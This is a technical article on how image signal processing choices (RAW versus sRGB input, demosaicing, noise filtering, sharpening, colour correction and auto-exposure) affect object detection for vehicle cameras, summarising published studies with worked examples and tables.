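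How well sRGB images are converted back to RAW can even determine which input gives better detection. In *ReRAW*, Berdan, Besbinar and colleagues (2025) trained a network to do this conversion for a particular camera. Most pixels in a RAW image are dark, so a converter trained on randomly chosen patches learns little about bright regions. They trained one version on random patches and another on patches spread evenly across brightness levels, and used each to convert a large set of driving images. They pretrained detectors on the converted images mixed with some real RAW images, then trained them further on real RAW images alone.

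In daylight, the detector YOLOX-s scored 65.4 with a pipeline that used sRGB throughout. With RAW training, it scored 62.6 using the random-patch converter and 65.9 using the balanced one, even though the two converters were almost equal on the usual measure of closeness to real RAW images (38.5 and 38.9 dB). A second detector, RTMDet-s, gained about five points over sRGB with either converter, so testing a single detector can't show whether a simulation is good enough.

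### Three reasons a score can change

A change to the ISP can lower a detector's score by destroying information, which retraining cannot restore, or by creating a mismatch with the training images, which retraining removes. It can also keep all the information but make the images harder to learn from, for example by crowding most pixel values near zero. Retraining on the same images does not remove this loss, but a better training method or a simple conversion of the values can.

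An engineer can measure the mismatch by training one detector on each pipeline and testing both detectors on both pipelines. In the example below, the new setting is a stronger noise filter and the scores are invented.

| | Tested on old setting | Tested on new setting |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained on old setting** | 50 | 38 |
| **Trained on new setting** | 41 | 46 |

A detector trained on the old filter setting scores 50 on images from that setting but 38 on images from the new one, a loss of 12 points. Retraining on the new setting raises the score to 46 and cuts the loss to 4, so the mismatch between training and test images caused the other 8. The retrained detector scores only 41 on images from the old setting, which is further evidence of mismatch because those images contain more detail than the blurred ones it was trained on.

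The loss of 12 points applies to a team that has to keep its current detector, and the loss of 4 applies to a team that plans to retrain. Molloy and colleagues measured the first kind of loss in their sweep. This may be why gamma was one of the most damaging settings near the default for their fixed detectors, but had no significant effect when Liu and colleagues trained a new detector for each gamma setting.

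We can't tell from the table whether the remaining 4 points come from lost information or from data in a form that is harder to learn from. Separating the two requires a change that can be undone exactly, so that no information is lost. Hansen and colleagues tested such a change on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. They scaled the pixel values to between 0 and 1 and raised them to powers from 1 to 10, in both the training and the test images. A power of 10 turns a mid-grey of 0.5 into about 0.001, but taking the tenth root restores it. At that power, accuracy averaged over five runs was 3.7 points lower than with the original images. Because the change can be undone, only the form of the data could have caused the drop.

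Training settings can also distort comparisons between RAW and sRGB images. When Hansen and colleagues first trained MobileNets on RAW images with the standard settings, accuracy swung widely. They fixed this by changing how quickly the network updates its running estimates of the average and spread of its internal values. A researcher who keeps the settings tuned for sRGB images could mistake this instability for a disadvantage of RAW.

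Noise filtering cannot be undone exactly, so evidence about its effect will be less direct. An engineer can train a larger network, or use more images, and see whether the gap between detectors trained on filtered and unfiltered images closes. If it does, the form of the filtered images probably caused the gap; otherwise, lost information is the more likely explanation. The engineer should train each detector several times, because a one-point difference can come from chance.

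### The same test on real RAW images

*Towards RAW Object Detection in Diverse Conditions* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024) ran the two-by-two test on 7,785 real RAW photographs of 62 kinds of object, taken in daylight, low light, rain and fog. It used the same detector design throughout, scored by AP50–95.

| | Tested on sRGB | Tested on RAW |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained on sRGB** | 34.0 | 28.0 |
| **Trained on RAW** | 21.2 | 34.8 |

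When training and test images matched, the RAW and sRGB scores differed by only 0.8 points. A mismatch lowered the score by 6.0 points for the detector trained on sRGB and by 13.6 for the one trained on RAW. An engineer who fed RAW images to an existing detector would therefore see a large drop in score, even though RAW was, if anything, the slightly better input.

The researchers had already demosaiced the RAW images in this test and applied a gamma curve, which probably made the images easier to learn from.

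Their results also support Liu and colleagues' point about starting weights, the values a network has learned before it trains on the new images. The RAW detector scored 33.7 when it started from weights learned on sRGB images, just below the sRGB detector's 34.0. It scored 34.1 when it started from weights learned on simulated RAW images, and 34.8 when the researchers also trained the starting network to imitate one that had learned from sRGB images. The choice of starting weights thus reversed the ranking of RAW and sRGB, but it changed the score by only about a point, so it can't explain a loss of ten points.

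Oala, Aversa and colleagues (2022), in *Data Models for Dataset Drift Controls in Machine Learning With Optical Images*, extended the test to 12 pipelines. They combined three demosaicing methods, two sharpeners and two noise filters, trained a network on each combination and tested it on all 12. The networks had to mark the pixels that belong to cars in real drone images, and were scored from 0 to 1 on the overlap with the correct pixels. The average score was 0.71 when the training and test pipelines matched and 0.65 when they differed. For one network, changing only the demosaicing method lowered the score from 0.70 to 0.67 or 0.66, depending on the new method.

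The same researchers tried the common shortcut of adding blur, noise and other distortions to the finished images instead of reprocessing the RAW files. The average then fell to 0.49, but the size of the drop means little by itself because the researchers chose how strong to make the distortions. The shortcut also changed which networks looked most robust. Only one of the top three under real pipeline changes was in the top three under the distortions. An engineer choosing between detectors for a new ISP should reprocess RAW frames, as Molloy and colleagues did.

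The strongest evidence that form matters comes from Ljungbergh, Johnander and colleagues (2023), in *Raw or Cooked?*. They trained Faster R-CNN three times on each version of PASCALRAW, the set of real daylight photographs. It scored 50.5 on sRGB images but 31.3 on the plain sensor mosaic. When they demosaiced the mosaic by simple averaging and added a gamma curve with an exponent learned during training, the score rose to 51.4.

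Neither step adds information about the scene or discards any measurement, so almost all of the 19-point loss came from the form of the input. The researchers' best version, which applied a different learned curve directly to the mosaic, scored 52.6, only 2.1 points above sRGB, which limits how much information the standard ISP could have destroyed. However, PASCALRAW has no small objects or night scenes, and the loss could be larger on a dark road.

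This best version did not demosaic, so demosaicing is not always necessary, despite the finding by Buckler and colleagues. The conflict with Liu and colleagues, whose detector lost nothing on the plain mosaic, is harder to explain. Both teams trained on the same kind of images they tested on, so retraining cannot explain the difference. The number of examples may be the cause. PASCALRAW has 6,550 labelled objects, whereas the simulated training scenes contained roughly 25,000 labelled cars, and a detector with more examples may cope better with the plain mosaic. Nobody has tested this by training one detector on different amounts of the same RAW images.

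Recent work suggests that how much accuracy detectors lose with plain RAW input depends heavily on the set-up. On PASCALRAW, a detector trained on plain RAW images reached an AP50 of 86.6 in *RAWild* (2026), compared with 64.7 in Ljungbergh and colleagues' test. In *RAWild*, a method that adapts the RAW values before detection scored 3 points higher than plain RAW on the normal images and 12 points higher on a low-light version. In *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025), detectors trained on a default ISP's output scored within a point of those trained on images that were only demosaiced. Fatima and colleagues found that detectors trained on RAW images with suitably scaled values could match, and sometimes beat, detectors trained on the same number of sRGB images.

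## Demosaicing, colour, noise reduction and sharpening

Demosaicing, noise reduction and sharpening replace each pixel's value with a weighted mix of the pixels around it, and the colour stages mix each pixel's own red, green and blue values. The weights determine how much of the signal from a small, faint object reaches the detector.

### Demosaicing across an edge

Bilinear interpolation, a simple demosaicing method, fills in a missing colour with the average of the nearest pixels that measured it. At a red pixel, the green estimate is the average of the pixels above, below, left and right, and the blue estimate is the average of the four diagonal ones. This works on smooth surfaces but fails at edges.

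In the patch below, a dark grey surface (20) meets a light grey one (100) between columns 3 and 4. Each letter gives the colour of the filter, and the rows repeat above and below.

| | Col. 1 | Col. 2 | Col. 3 | Col. 4 | Col. 5 | Col. 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 2** | G 20 | B 20 | G 20 | B 100 | G 100 | B 100 |
| **Row 3** | R 20 | G 20 | R 20 | G 100 | R 100 | G 100 |
| **Row 4** | G 20 | B 20 | G 20 | B 100 | G 100 | B 100 |

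Both surfaces are neutral, so a perfect result has equal red, green and blue values everywhere. Three methods give these values (red, green, blue) for row 3:

| Method | Col. 2 | Col. 3 | Col. 4 | Col. 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20, 20, 20 | 20, 20, 20 | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100 |
| Bilinear | 20, 20, 20 | 20, 40, 60 | 60, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100 |
| Malvar | 10, 20, 25 | 20, 30, 45 | 90, 100, 115 | 100, 110, 115 |
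| Edge-aware | 20, 20, 20 | 20, 20, 20 | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100 |

In column 3, bilinear interpolation averages three dark green values and one bright one to get 40, and two dark blue values and two bright ones to get 60. The dark grey pixel turns blue and its neighbour in column 4 turns cyan, an error called false colour. The edge also blurs, because red and blue now pass through an intermediate value of 60, in different columns. In row 4, the green value in column 3 is 20 instead of 40, and this alternation between rows produces the staircase pattern.

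The Malvar method corrects the bilinear estimate using the colour that the pixel did measure. If a red pixel is darker than the reds around it, it probably sits on a dark detail, so its green should be lower too:

green = bilinear green + ½ × (red here − average of the four nearest reds)

The measured red in column 3 is 20 and the nearest reds average 40, so the green estimate falls from 40 to 30. Getreuer (2011) explains in *Malvar-He-Cutler Linear Image Demosaicking* that the inventors chose the weights (½, ⅝ and ¾ for the different cases) to minimise the error on a standard set of photographs, then rounded them so that a chip needs only whole-number arithmetic.

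Malvar, He and Cutler, in *High-quality linear interpolation for demosaicing of Bayer-patterned color images*, reported a gain of over 5.5 dB in peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) over bilinear interpolation. PSNR rises by 10 dB for each tenfold fall in the average squared error, so a 5.5 dB gain cuts that error by a factor of about 3.5. In the patch above, the correction cuts the squared error by more than half, but it introduces errors in columns 2 and 5, which bilinear interpolation got right.

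Edge-aware methods, such as Hamilton-Adams, compare how much the image changes horizontally and vertically, then interpolate along the direction that changes less. In column 3 the greens above and below are both 20, so interpolating vertically gives the correct value. Hamilton-Adams then fills in red and blue from their differences with green, which are zero on a grey surface. Fine texture can mislead the direction test, and the method's ranking differed between the two images Getreuer compared. On one, bilinear interpolation scored 25.6 dB, Malvar 31.2 dB and Hamilton-Adams 31.6 dB. On the other, Hamilton-Adams scored lowest, though all three were within half a decibel of each other.

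Noise removes most of the advantage of a better demosaicing method. Jin, Facciolo and Morel (2020), in *A Review of an Old Dilemma*, added noise of known strength to test images and measured the average error after demosaicing on the 0-to-255 scale. With almost no noise (a standard deviation of 1), the error was 5.0 for Hamilton-Adams and 3.2 for a neural network. With a standard deviation of 20, the errors were 17.8 and 18.0. A method that needs more computation is therefore worth using mainly in daylight, when images have little noise.

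### What demosaicing errors do to a detector

False colour affects a strip about two pixels wide at each edge, whatever the object's size. This hardly matters on a car 200 pixels wide, but on a pedestrian 6 pixels wide, one column on each side of the body has the wrong colour, a third of the body's width. Shrinking the frame before detection averages away both the strip and most of the pedestrian, so the choice of demosaicing method matters most to a detector that processes distant parts of the road at full resolution. Yahiaoui and colleagues add that staircase edges can cause errors in software that tracks movement between frames, because the false steps make an edge seem to slide along itself.

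The measured effect of demosaicing on detection is small. Changing the demosaicing method was the least harmful of the eight changes that Molloy and colleagues tested. *Raw Camera Data Object Detectors* removes demosaicing and reports eleven retrained versions of a network, cross-tested on colour frames and on Bayer frames made from KITTI, a public set of driving images. Average precision varied by less than 1%, and the position of the colour filters made little difference. However, KITTI's images had already been demosaiced, so the Bayer frames were cleaner than a real sensor's.

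The Malvar method is a sensible choice for most detectors. It removes the worst colour errors with little computation, and nothing in the detection studies justifies using much more.

### What clear pixels gain and lose

A clear pixel gathers light of every colour, so it has a higher signal-to-noise ratio than a pixel behind a colour filter. Suppose a pixel behind an ideal red, green or blue filter would collect 100 electrons. A clear pixel would then collect 300. The random variation in such a count is the square root of the count, so the clear pixel's signal is about 17 times its noise, compared with 10 times for a green pixel.

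An RCCB sensor has no green pixels, so the ISP has to calculate green as clear minus red minus blue. The green value is still 100, but the combined noise of the three measurements is 22, so the signal is only 4.5 times the noise. Brightness is much cleaner but green is much noisier, which suits a detector that finds cars by their outlines but is bad for one that has to read a traffic light.

Texas Instruments says its ISP can process RCCB images through the same stages as Bayer images, but white balance then needs strong gains, which amplify noise. With RCCC, its chip skips the later colour stages. In the case where red and yellow lights became indistinguishable, Imatest suspected the colour correction matrix, which may have pushed the red channel past its limit in order to reproduce normal colours. If so, the difference between the lights was still present before colour correction. A team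 with an RCCB camera could classify traffic lights from those earlier values, and Imatest offers a set of equations for separating red, yellow and green.

RCCC sensors identify only red reliably. According to indie Semiconductor's *Driver Safety and Automation*, they make yellow and white road markings harder to tell apart, and software could also confuse yellow lights with green ones. The company sells into this market and gives no error rates. *4×4 RGBC*, an AutoSens conference talk, proposes a compromise that makes half the pixels clear and divides the rest among red, green and blue in Bayer-like proportions. This keeps green pixels, but the colour samples are further apart than in a Bayer sensor, so demosaicing has to estimate more of the missing colour.

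### White balance and the correction matrix

White balance and colour correction are simple multiplications. Guo, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Dark-ISP*, write them as

corrected colour = C × B × W × RAW values

where the RAW values are the red, two greens and blue of one Bayer block. W multiplies each value by its own gain, B averages the two greens, and C is a 3 × 3 correction matrix that mixes the three colours.

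If a grey wall under a warm lamp reads red 80, green 50 and blue 25, white-balance gains of 0.625, 1 and 2 bring all three to 50, but they also double the noise in blue. If the first row of the colour correction matrix is then 1.6, −0.5 and −0.1, the new red is 1.6 times red, minus half of green, minus a tenth of blue. These weights add up to 1, so grey stays grey. But if the three channels have equal and independent noise, the new red has 1.7 times as much noise (the square root of 1.6² + 0.5² + 0.1²).

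Wide-angle cameras need another correction before white balance. Yahiaoui and colleagues explain that a fisheye lens makes the centre of the image reddish and the edges darker and cyan. The ISP compensates with gains that increase towards the edges, which also increases the noise there. If the correction is wrong, white balance will be wrong too, because it calculates its gains from the corrected image.

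A retrained detector gains little from the colour correction matrix, because its first layer also computes weighted sums of the three colours and can learn a fixed correction itself. White balance is different because its gains change with the light, and a first layer with fixed weights can't adjust to them. The evidence fits the argument about the matrix, which made no significant difference to the retrained network in *Raw Camera Data Object Detectors*.

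Fixed detectors depend more on colour, and to different degrees. When Molloy and colleagues rotated the hue to imitate bad white balance, RT-DETR was the most robust, and the scores of the two detectors that take low-resolution images fell proportionally more than the others'. These scores don't cover traffic lights, brake lights or yellow lane markings, whose meaning depends on colour. A team that weakens or removes the colour stages needs a separate test of how often the system confuses one light or marking with another.

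### Shot noise and read noise

Light arrives as separate photons, and the number that reach a pixel varies at random from one exposure to the next. This variation, called shot noise, has a standard deviation equal to the square root of the average count. The sensor's electronics add read noise, which is roughly the same in bright and dark pixels. The table assumes a read noise of 3 electrons.

| Average count | Shot noise | Total noise | Signal ÷ noise |
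|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 25 | 5 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.6 | 1.1 |

Read noise is negligible in daylight, but in the darkest row it is larger than the shot noise, and the signal barely exceeds the total noise. Raising the sensor's gain brightens the picture but does not improve the signal-to-noise ratio much, because it amplifies the shot noise too.

For simulations, engineers usually model a RAW value as a scaled random photon count plus Gaussian noise, clipped at black and at the sensor's maximum. In *Dirty Pixels*, Diamond, Sitzmann and colleagues measured the strength of both sources of randomness in phone cameras by photographing a chart of grey patches at several gain settings and recording how much the values varied within each patch.

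### How the bilateral filter erases small objects

The bilateral filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. A pixel counts for more if it is close and if its brightness is similar:

output(p) = Σ w(p, q) × I(q) ÷ Σ w(p, q)

w(p, q) = exp(−distance² ÷ 2σ<sub>s</sub>²) × exp(−(I(p) − I(q))² ÷ 2σ<sub>r</sub>²)

Here I(q) is the brightness of pixel q, and the sums run over a window around p. σ<sub>s</sub> controls how far the blur reaches, and σ<sub>r</sub> controls how different in brightness two pixels can be and still blend. Across a strong edge the second factor is nearly zero, so the filter barely mixes the two sides.

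Faint edges don't have this protection. For example, a pedestrian might be only 2 pixels wide, with a brightness of 80 against a road of 100, and the filter might average seven pixels in a row. For simplicity, this example assumes that distance has no effect.

| | Pedestrian | Road beside it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80 | 100 | 20 |
| σ<sub>r</sub> = 10 | 85 | 99 | 14 |
| σ<sub>r</sub> = 30 | 93 | 95 | 2 |

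With the stronger setting, the pedestrian has almost disappeared. A pedestrian 20 pixels wide would keep the full difference of 20 in the middle of the body, where every pixel in the window is 80. Strong filtering therefore removes distant people first, which explains the rise in missed objects that Molloy and colleagues measured.

A low σ<sub>r</sub> leaves too much noise in night images. If the noise has a standard deviation of 15, two pixels of the same road typically differ by 21, and a filter with σ<sub>r</sub> = 10 hardly blends them. A setting high enough to smooth the road also blends the pedestrian into it, because the filter compares single pixels and a difference of 20 between pedestrian and road is within the range of the noise.

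A detector does better because it can combine evidence from the whole body. If a pedestrian covers 6 × 16 pixels, the noise in the average of those 96 pixels is only 1.5, so a difference of 20 is easy to detect. This is a strong argument for keeping noise filtering light if the detector was trained on noisy images. A fixed detector trained only on clean photographs may mistake the noise for texture, and some filtering can then help more than it harms.

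### Why noise changes after demosaicing

Demosaicing uses every measurement several times, so it links the errors of neighbouring pixels and also those of the three colours.

Jin and colleagues measured the result with noise that had a standard deviation of 20. They split the noise into a brightness part, which is the error shared by red, green and blue, and two colour parts, which are the differences in error between them.

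| | Brightness | Colour, first axis | Colour, second axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before demosaicing | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| After a simple method (RI) | 715 | 168 | 94 |
| After a neural network | 972 | 43 | 55 |

If the three colours of every pixel had exactly the same error, the brightness variance would triple to 1,200 and the colour variance would be zero. The noise in the neural network's output is close to this case. Its brightness noise has a standard deviation 1.56 times the original, which explains the advice to set a filter that runs after demosaicing for about 1.5 times the sensor's noise.

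Ignoring this advice lowers image quality. On images demosaiced by the neural network, Jin and colleagues got 27.3 dB when they set the noise filter to the sensor's true noise level and 29.4 dB at 1.5 times that level. With Hamilton-Adams demosaicing, the gain was about 1 dB. The remaining colour noise is also harder to remove, because it forms blotches several pixels across, which a small filter treats as part of the scene.

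Filtering before demosaicing avoids the blotches. It also suits most demosaicing methods, which assume a clean input, because noise can make an edge-aware method choose the wrong interpolation direction. However, many such filters work on a half-size image, in which a pedestrian 6 pixels wide is only 3 pixels wide. These comparisons measure image quality, not detection accuracy, so an engineer choosing the order for a detector should test both on labelled night frames.

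### Training noise reduction and recognition together

Because cleaning an image conflicts with keeping its detail, Diamond and colleagues trained image processing and classification as one network in *Dirty Pixels*, first posted in January 2017 and published in revised form in 2021. A small image-processing network cleans and demosaics the RAW image and passes it to a MobileNet classifier. Both are trained only on whether the classifier names the object correctly, so the first network is not rewarded for producing a pleasant picture.

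The network first applies the Anscombe transform, 2 × √(x + ⅜), where x is the photon count, to make the noise about equally strong at every brightness. A count of 25 with a noise of 5 becomes 10.1, and a count of 10,000 with a noise of 100 becomes 200, both with a noise of about 1. The cleaning steps that follow can therefore treat dark and bright areas alike. After each step, the network pulls its estimate back towards the values the sensor measured.

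They tested it on ImageNet photographs with simulated phone-camera noise. The table gives the percentage of images each system named correctly on its first guess.

| System | 3 lux | 6 lux | 2 to 200 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware ISP, classifier trained on ordinary images | 0.2 | 1.7 | 17.8 |
| Hardware ISP, classifier retrained on its output | 23.5 | 36.1 | 21.8 |
| Bilinear demosaicing only, classifier trained from scratch | 23.5 | 32.7 | 42.7 |
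| Cleaning network and classifier trained together | 30.5 | 43.6 | 48.5 |

Retraining alone raised the score at 3 lux from almost zero to 23.5, so most of the initial failure came from unfamiliar images. The joint system added another 7 points at 3 lux and scored highest in every column. The hardware ISP looks worst over the wide range of light levels, but the comparison is slightly uneven because the classifiers behind the ISP started from weights learned on ordinary images, while the one without an ISP was trained from scratch.

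On 1,103 real photographs from a Google Pixel phone, the joint system classified 33.1% correctly, compared with 27.0% for the classifier given only demosaiced images. Without the Anscombe transform, the joint system got 28.5%, so most of the gain came from the transform, which accounts for the physics of the noise. The joint system's processed images were worse than those of a conventional ISP by the usual measures of picture quality. Diamond and colleagues suggest that the network raised contrast around the parts that identify an object and smoothed large plain areas. This is plausible, but they based it on a few example images and did not test it directly.

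This was image classification with phone cameras, and later work tried the idea on detection. Guo, Gao and colleagues trained the same detector design on four versions of low-light RAW photographs. The first came from a default ISP, the second from demosaicing alone, and the third from SID, a network that learns to clean dark images before the detector is trained. The fourth came from their own Dark-ISP module, which they trained together with the detector. Dark-ISP applies a colour matrix and a brightness curve, adjusted to the image, to each pixel, and has no stage that averages neighbouring pixels to remove noise. LOD and NOD are two public sets of night photographs.

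| Input to the detector | LOD | NOD, Sony camera | NOD, Nikon camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default ISP | 67.3 | 28.3 | 27.4 |
| Demosaicing only | 65.1 | 19.7 | 27.6 |
| Separate noise-reduction network (SID) | 64.7 | 27.4 | 22.2 |
| Dark-ISP | 70.4 | 31.5 | 29.9 |

The separate network for cleaning dark images helped on the Sony images, hurt on the Nikon images and never beat the default ISP. Guo, Gao and colleagues conclude that making the images resemble the kind the detector was pretrained on matters more than removing noise. The test sets have only 321 to 430 images each, so the gaps of one or two points may be chance, but the cleaning network's 5-point loss is hard to explain that way.

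Researchers have since moved further from restoring a picture. *SimROD* (2025) sharpens local detail for the detector using the green channel, which carries more detail because a Bayer sensor has twice as many green pixels as red or blue. *ILLRAW* (2026) argues for adapting RAW images directly to the detector's features instead of reconstructing a pleasing image first. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* describes a module with only about 3,000 parameters that processes a 3,840 × 2,160 frame in under 27 milliseconds. That is just fast enough for a camera running at 30 frames a second if the detector runs in parallel.

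### The unsharp mask

The unsharp mask, the usual sharpening method, follows this formula:

output = I + g × (I − blur(I))

where g is the gain. Take the edge from the demosaicing example, 20, 20, 20, 100, 100, 100, and a blur that gives half the weight to a pixel and a quarter to each neighbour. With a gain of 1, the result is 20, 20, 0, 120, 100, 100. The step at the edge has grown from 80 to 120, and a dark line and a bright line now run along it. These are the halos.

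Sharpening also amplifies random noise. In the same example, independent noise becomes 1.54 times as strong while the step becomes 1.5 times as large, so the edge stands out from the noise no better than before. Most ISPs therefore ignore detail below a threshold and limit how much any pixel can change. The threshold keeps noise down in plain areas, but a distant pedestrian who differs only slightly from the road also falls below it. Sharpening then strengthens the edges that were already easy to find. It can also strengthen fine patterns that an attacker has put on a sign.

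### What happened when Valeo sharpened the images

Despite this, sharpening sometimes helps a great deal. Yahiaoui and colleagues applied different sharpening and contrast filters to 20 videos from fisheye cameras in cars, then ran a lightweight pedestrian detector on them. The detector was designed for people up to 8 metres away and used a fast classical method to propose candidates and a small neural network to check them.

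They sharpened the images in two ways. The Laplacian filter adds to each pixel the difference between it and its four or eight nearest neighbours, and they applied the unsharp mask with blurs of three sizes. For contrast they used CLAHE, which divides the image into tiles and stretches the brightness range of each, up to a limit.

| Filter | Pedestrians found | False boxes per frame |
|---|---|---|
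| None | 74.4% | 0.100 |
| Laplacian, 4 neighbours | 81.7% | 0.109 |
| Laplacian, 8 neighbours | 88.8% | 0.118 |
| Unsharp mask, 3 × 3 blur | 72.1% | 0.091 |
| Unsharp mask, 9 × 9 blur | 71.2% | 0.090 |
| Unsharp mask, 19 × 19 blur | 72.8% | 0.095 |
| CLAHE, limit 2, 8 × 8 tiles | 81.0% | 0.110 |
| CLAHE, limit 2, 16 × 16 tiles | 84.4% | 0.098 |
| CLAHE, limit 10, 16 × 16 tiles | 76.2% | 0.043 |
| CLAHE, limit 40, 16 × 16 tiles | 64.5% | 0.022 |

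Sharpening changed the pedestrian detection rate by between −3.2 and +14.43 percentage points, and adjusting contrast changed it by about 10 points in either direction. The filter with the best detection result left visible noise and halos, while images processed with unsharp masks looked better to people but gave slightly worse detection.

A filter that finds fewer pedestrians and also draws fewer false boxes, like the unsharp mask, may only have lowered the detector's confidence scores, which a lower confidence threshold could offset. CLAHE with 16 × 16 tiles was a real improvement at two settings. With a clip limit of 2, it found 10 points more pedestrians with no more false boxes, and with a limit of 10, it cut false boxes by more than half and still found slightly more pedestrians.

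Yahiaoui and colleagues' results do not show that the Laplacian is a better method than the unsharp mask, because they applied the two at very different strengths. The unsharp mask gave the blurred copy a weight of 0.5, which amplifies noise at most 1.5 times. A Laplacian added at full strength amplifies it 5.4 times with four neighbours and 9.4 times with eight. This detector may just have worked better with strong sharpening, since fisheye lenses lose sharpness towards the edges of the image.

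The same filters harmed other software that uses the camera. Cars estimate distance and their own movement by matching distinctive points between frames. Laplacian sharpening always lowered the share of correct matches, and contrast enhancement usually did. A team that sharpens the image for its pedestrian detector should check how this affects parking and navigation.

The gain was smaller in a larger test on 93 videos, where the researchers combined the Laplacian with CLAHE and tried a range of settings. Without filters, the detector found 78.7% of pedestrians with 0.055 false boxes per frame. The setting that found the most pedestrians found 83%, but false boxes rose to 0.095 per frame. The best compromise found 81% with 0.069 false boxes per frame. The researchers chose and scored these settings on the same videos, so even these gains are probably somewhat overstated.

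The researchers had no labelled RAW images, so all of these videos had already gone through an ISP, including any sharpening it applied. The results therefore show how the detector responds to a second round of processing. Molloy and colleagues ranked sharpening among the most harmful stages to change, but they used larger detectors, ordinary lenses and an extreme range of settings. Moderately stronger sharpening is worth trying on RAW frames from a fisheye camera if the detector is small, but the default is the safer starting point for a modern detector trained on ordinary photographs.

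## Choosing exposure, dynamic range and tone mapping

Noise filters and sharpeners can only work with detail that the sensor recorded and the ISP kept. In a high-contrast road scene, the sensor may clip a sunlit road to its maximum value, or record a dark pavement so faintly that noise hides it. Tone mapping may then give the same 8-bit value to two surfaces that had different values in the sensor's data.

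Exposure is hardest to set in low sun, near oncoming headlamps and at tunnel exits. Luminance, the brightness of a surface or lamp, ranges from about 0.0001 candelas per square metre under starlight to 1.6 billion in direct sunlight, according to *Neural Auto-Exposure for High-Dynamic Range Object Detection* (Onzon, Mannan and Heide, 2021). A typical outdoor scene covers about 120 dB, while a single exposure of an ordinary sensor covers 60 to 70 dB. *Neural Exposure Fusion for High-Dynamic Range Object Detection* (Onzon, Bömer and colleagues, 2024) gives a range of up to 180 dB, or a billion to one, for the worst cases, such as facing the sun among large shadows. Automotive HDR sensors cover 120 to 140 dB, so even these sensors need a well-chosen exposure.

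The number of bits also limits the dynamic range. Each bit doubles the number of levels and adds about 6 dB, so a linear scale can hold at most 48 dB in 8 bits, 72 dB in 12 bits and 144 dB in 24 bits.

### Setting the exposure

Unlike a higher gain, a longer exposure collects more light, but it also adds motion blur. Suppose a car turns 90° in four seconds, and its front camera has a 90° field of view and takes images 3,848 pixels wide. The centre of the image moves 11 pixels during a 15-millisecond exposure and 38 pixels during a 50-millisecond one. A pedestrian 50 metres away is only about 19 pixels wide. Onzon and colleagues' 2021 system capped the exposure at 15 milliseconds and raised the gain only when that was not enough.

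The simplest automatic control aims for an average of half the sensor's maximum:

new exposure = old exposure × ½ × maximum value ÷ average pixel value

Setting exposure from the frame's average brightness can fail in a tunnel. Suppose a 12-bit sensor, with a maximum reading of 4,095, records dark walls at 200 across 90% of the frame and a daylit exit at 3,000 across the other 10%. The average is 480, so the software raises the exposure about 4.3 times to bring the average to the middle of the range. The walls rise to 853, but the exit clips at 4,095. A car in the exit that had read 2,000 also clips, which makes it indistinguishable from the daylight around it.

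Some methods choose the exposure for strong local contrast instead of a target average brightness. *Reproducible Evaluation of Camera Auto-Exposure Methods in the Field* (2025) describes one that simulates seven brighter and darker versions of the latest frame and picks the exposure with the strongest edges. The paper is about estimating a camera's position, though, and strong edges on a building help with that as much as edges on a pedestrian.

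Liu and colleagues used a simpler method that gives the centre of the frame more weight when setting exposure. Between 10 and 500 lux, their car detector did about as well on average with this method as with bracketing, which merges several exposures. However, their simulated scenes had only modest contrast, and they expected bracketing to help in some cases.

### Training the exposure control with the detector

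In 2021, Onzon and colleagues tested whether better exposure control could make an ordinary sensor an alternative to an HDR one. They trained a network to set the next frame's exposure based on the current frame. One part of the network takes 59 brightness histograms as input, covering the whole frame and smaller regions of it. Another part reuses features that the detector has already computed, so the exposure can depend on what is in the scene. The network outputs an exposure correction factor between 0.1 and 10.

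Such a network is hard to train on recorded video because the exposure can't be changed afterwards. The researchers therefore recorded 1,600 pairs of consecutive frames with an HDR camera and simulated what a 12-bit sensor would have recorded at any exposure. They simulated the first frame up to ten times too bright or too dark, applied the network's correction to the second, and ran an ISP and a detector on the result. They then used the detector's errors to train the network, ISP and detector together.

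The test used 400 more pairs, with starting exposures that were too high or too low by a fixed factor. The scores are AP50, averaged over six classes.

| Starting error | Average-based control | Contrast-based control | Trained control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 30.9 | 31.7 | 34.0 |
| 4 times | 30.0 | 28.9 | 34.1 |
| 10 times | 26.8 | 22.9 | 33.4 |

The paper's headline gain of 6.6 points comes from the bottom row, where the camera starts with a very bad exposure. In the top row, the gain over the better standard method is 2.3 points. Retraining the detector on the simulated captures improved the score more than changing the exposure method did. With average-based control, retraining raised the score in the mildest test from 18.9 to 30.9.

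The researchers also put two cameras side by side behind a windscreen, one with the trained exposure control and one with the average-based one, and drove through European cities and several tunnels by day. They repeated the route the next day with the cameras swapped. Over 3,140 labelled frames for each method, the trained control scored 32.4 and the average-based one 28.8, a gain of 3.6 points. This result is the better guide to ordinary driving, although the test included no night scenes.

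The system also smooths its exposure corrections by applying only a tenth of each one, measured on a logarithmic scale. Even if the network always predicted the right exposure, the camera would need 22 frames to close 90% of the gap, or 0.7 seconds at 30 frames a second. A car at 100 km/h travels about 20 metres in that time. Smoothing keeps the image brightness from flickering, but a team should measure the delay at a tunnel exit.

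Yan, Bryson and Dansereau (2025), in *JOCA*, found that the 2021 training simulated noise but not motion blur, so nothing penalised long exposures. When they raised the noise in their own simulation, the network lengthened the exposure and lowered the gain, and the extra blur hurt detection. To correct this, they try four slightly different settings at intervals during training, render the blurred images, and train the network towards the setting with the best detection score.

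Yan and colleagues also let a search program choose the image sensor. On real frames from Waymo's public driving data, with noise and blur added in software, AP50–95 rose from 31.6 with a fixed-camera system to 33.1 in normal conditions, and from 26.9 to 31.7 with four times the blur. Part of the gain therefore comes from the sensor. When they froze the detector instead of training it alongside the rest, the score in the simulated driving test fell from 32.5 to 23.3.

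Using one exposure for the whole frame still forces a compromise in a tunnel. *Neural Block-wise Auto-exposure for Single-Shot High Dynamic Range Imaging* (2026) gives each block of 16 × 16 pixels its own exposure time. It sets these times using a RAW image because an sRGB image is a poor measure of the light in highlights and shadows. The method is meant to capture detail in a single shot, and whether it helps detection is a separate question.

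### Merging several exposures

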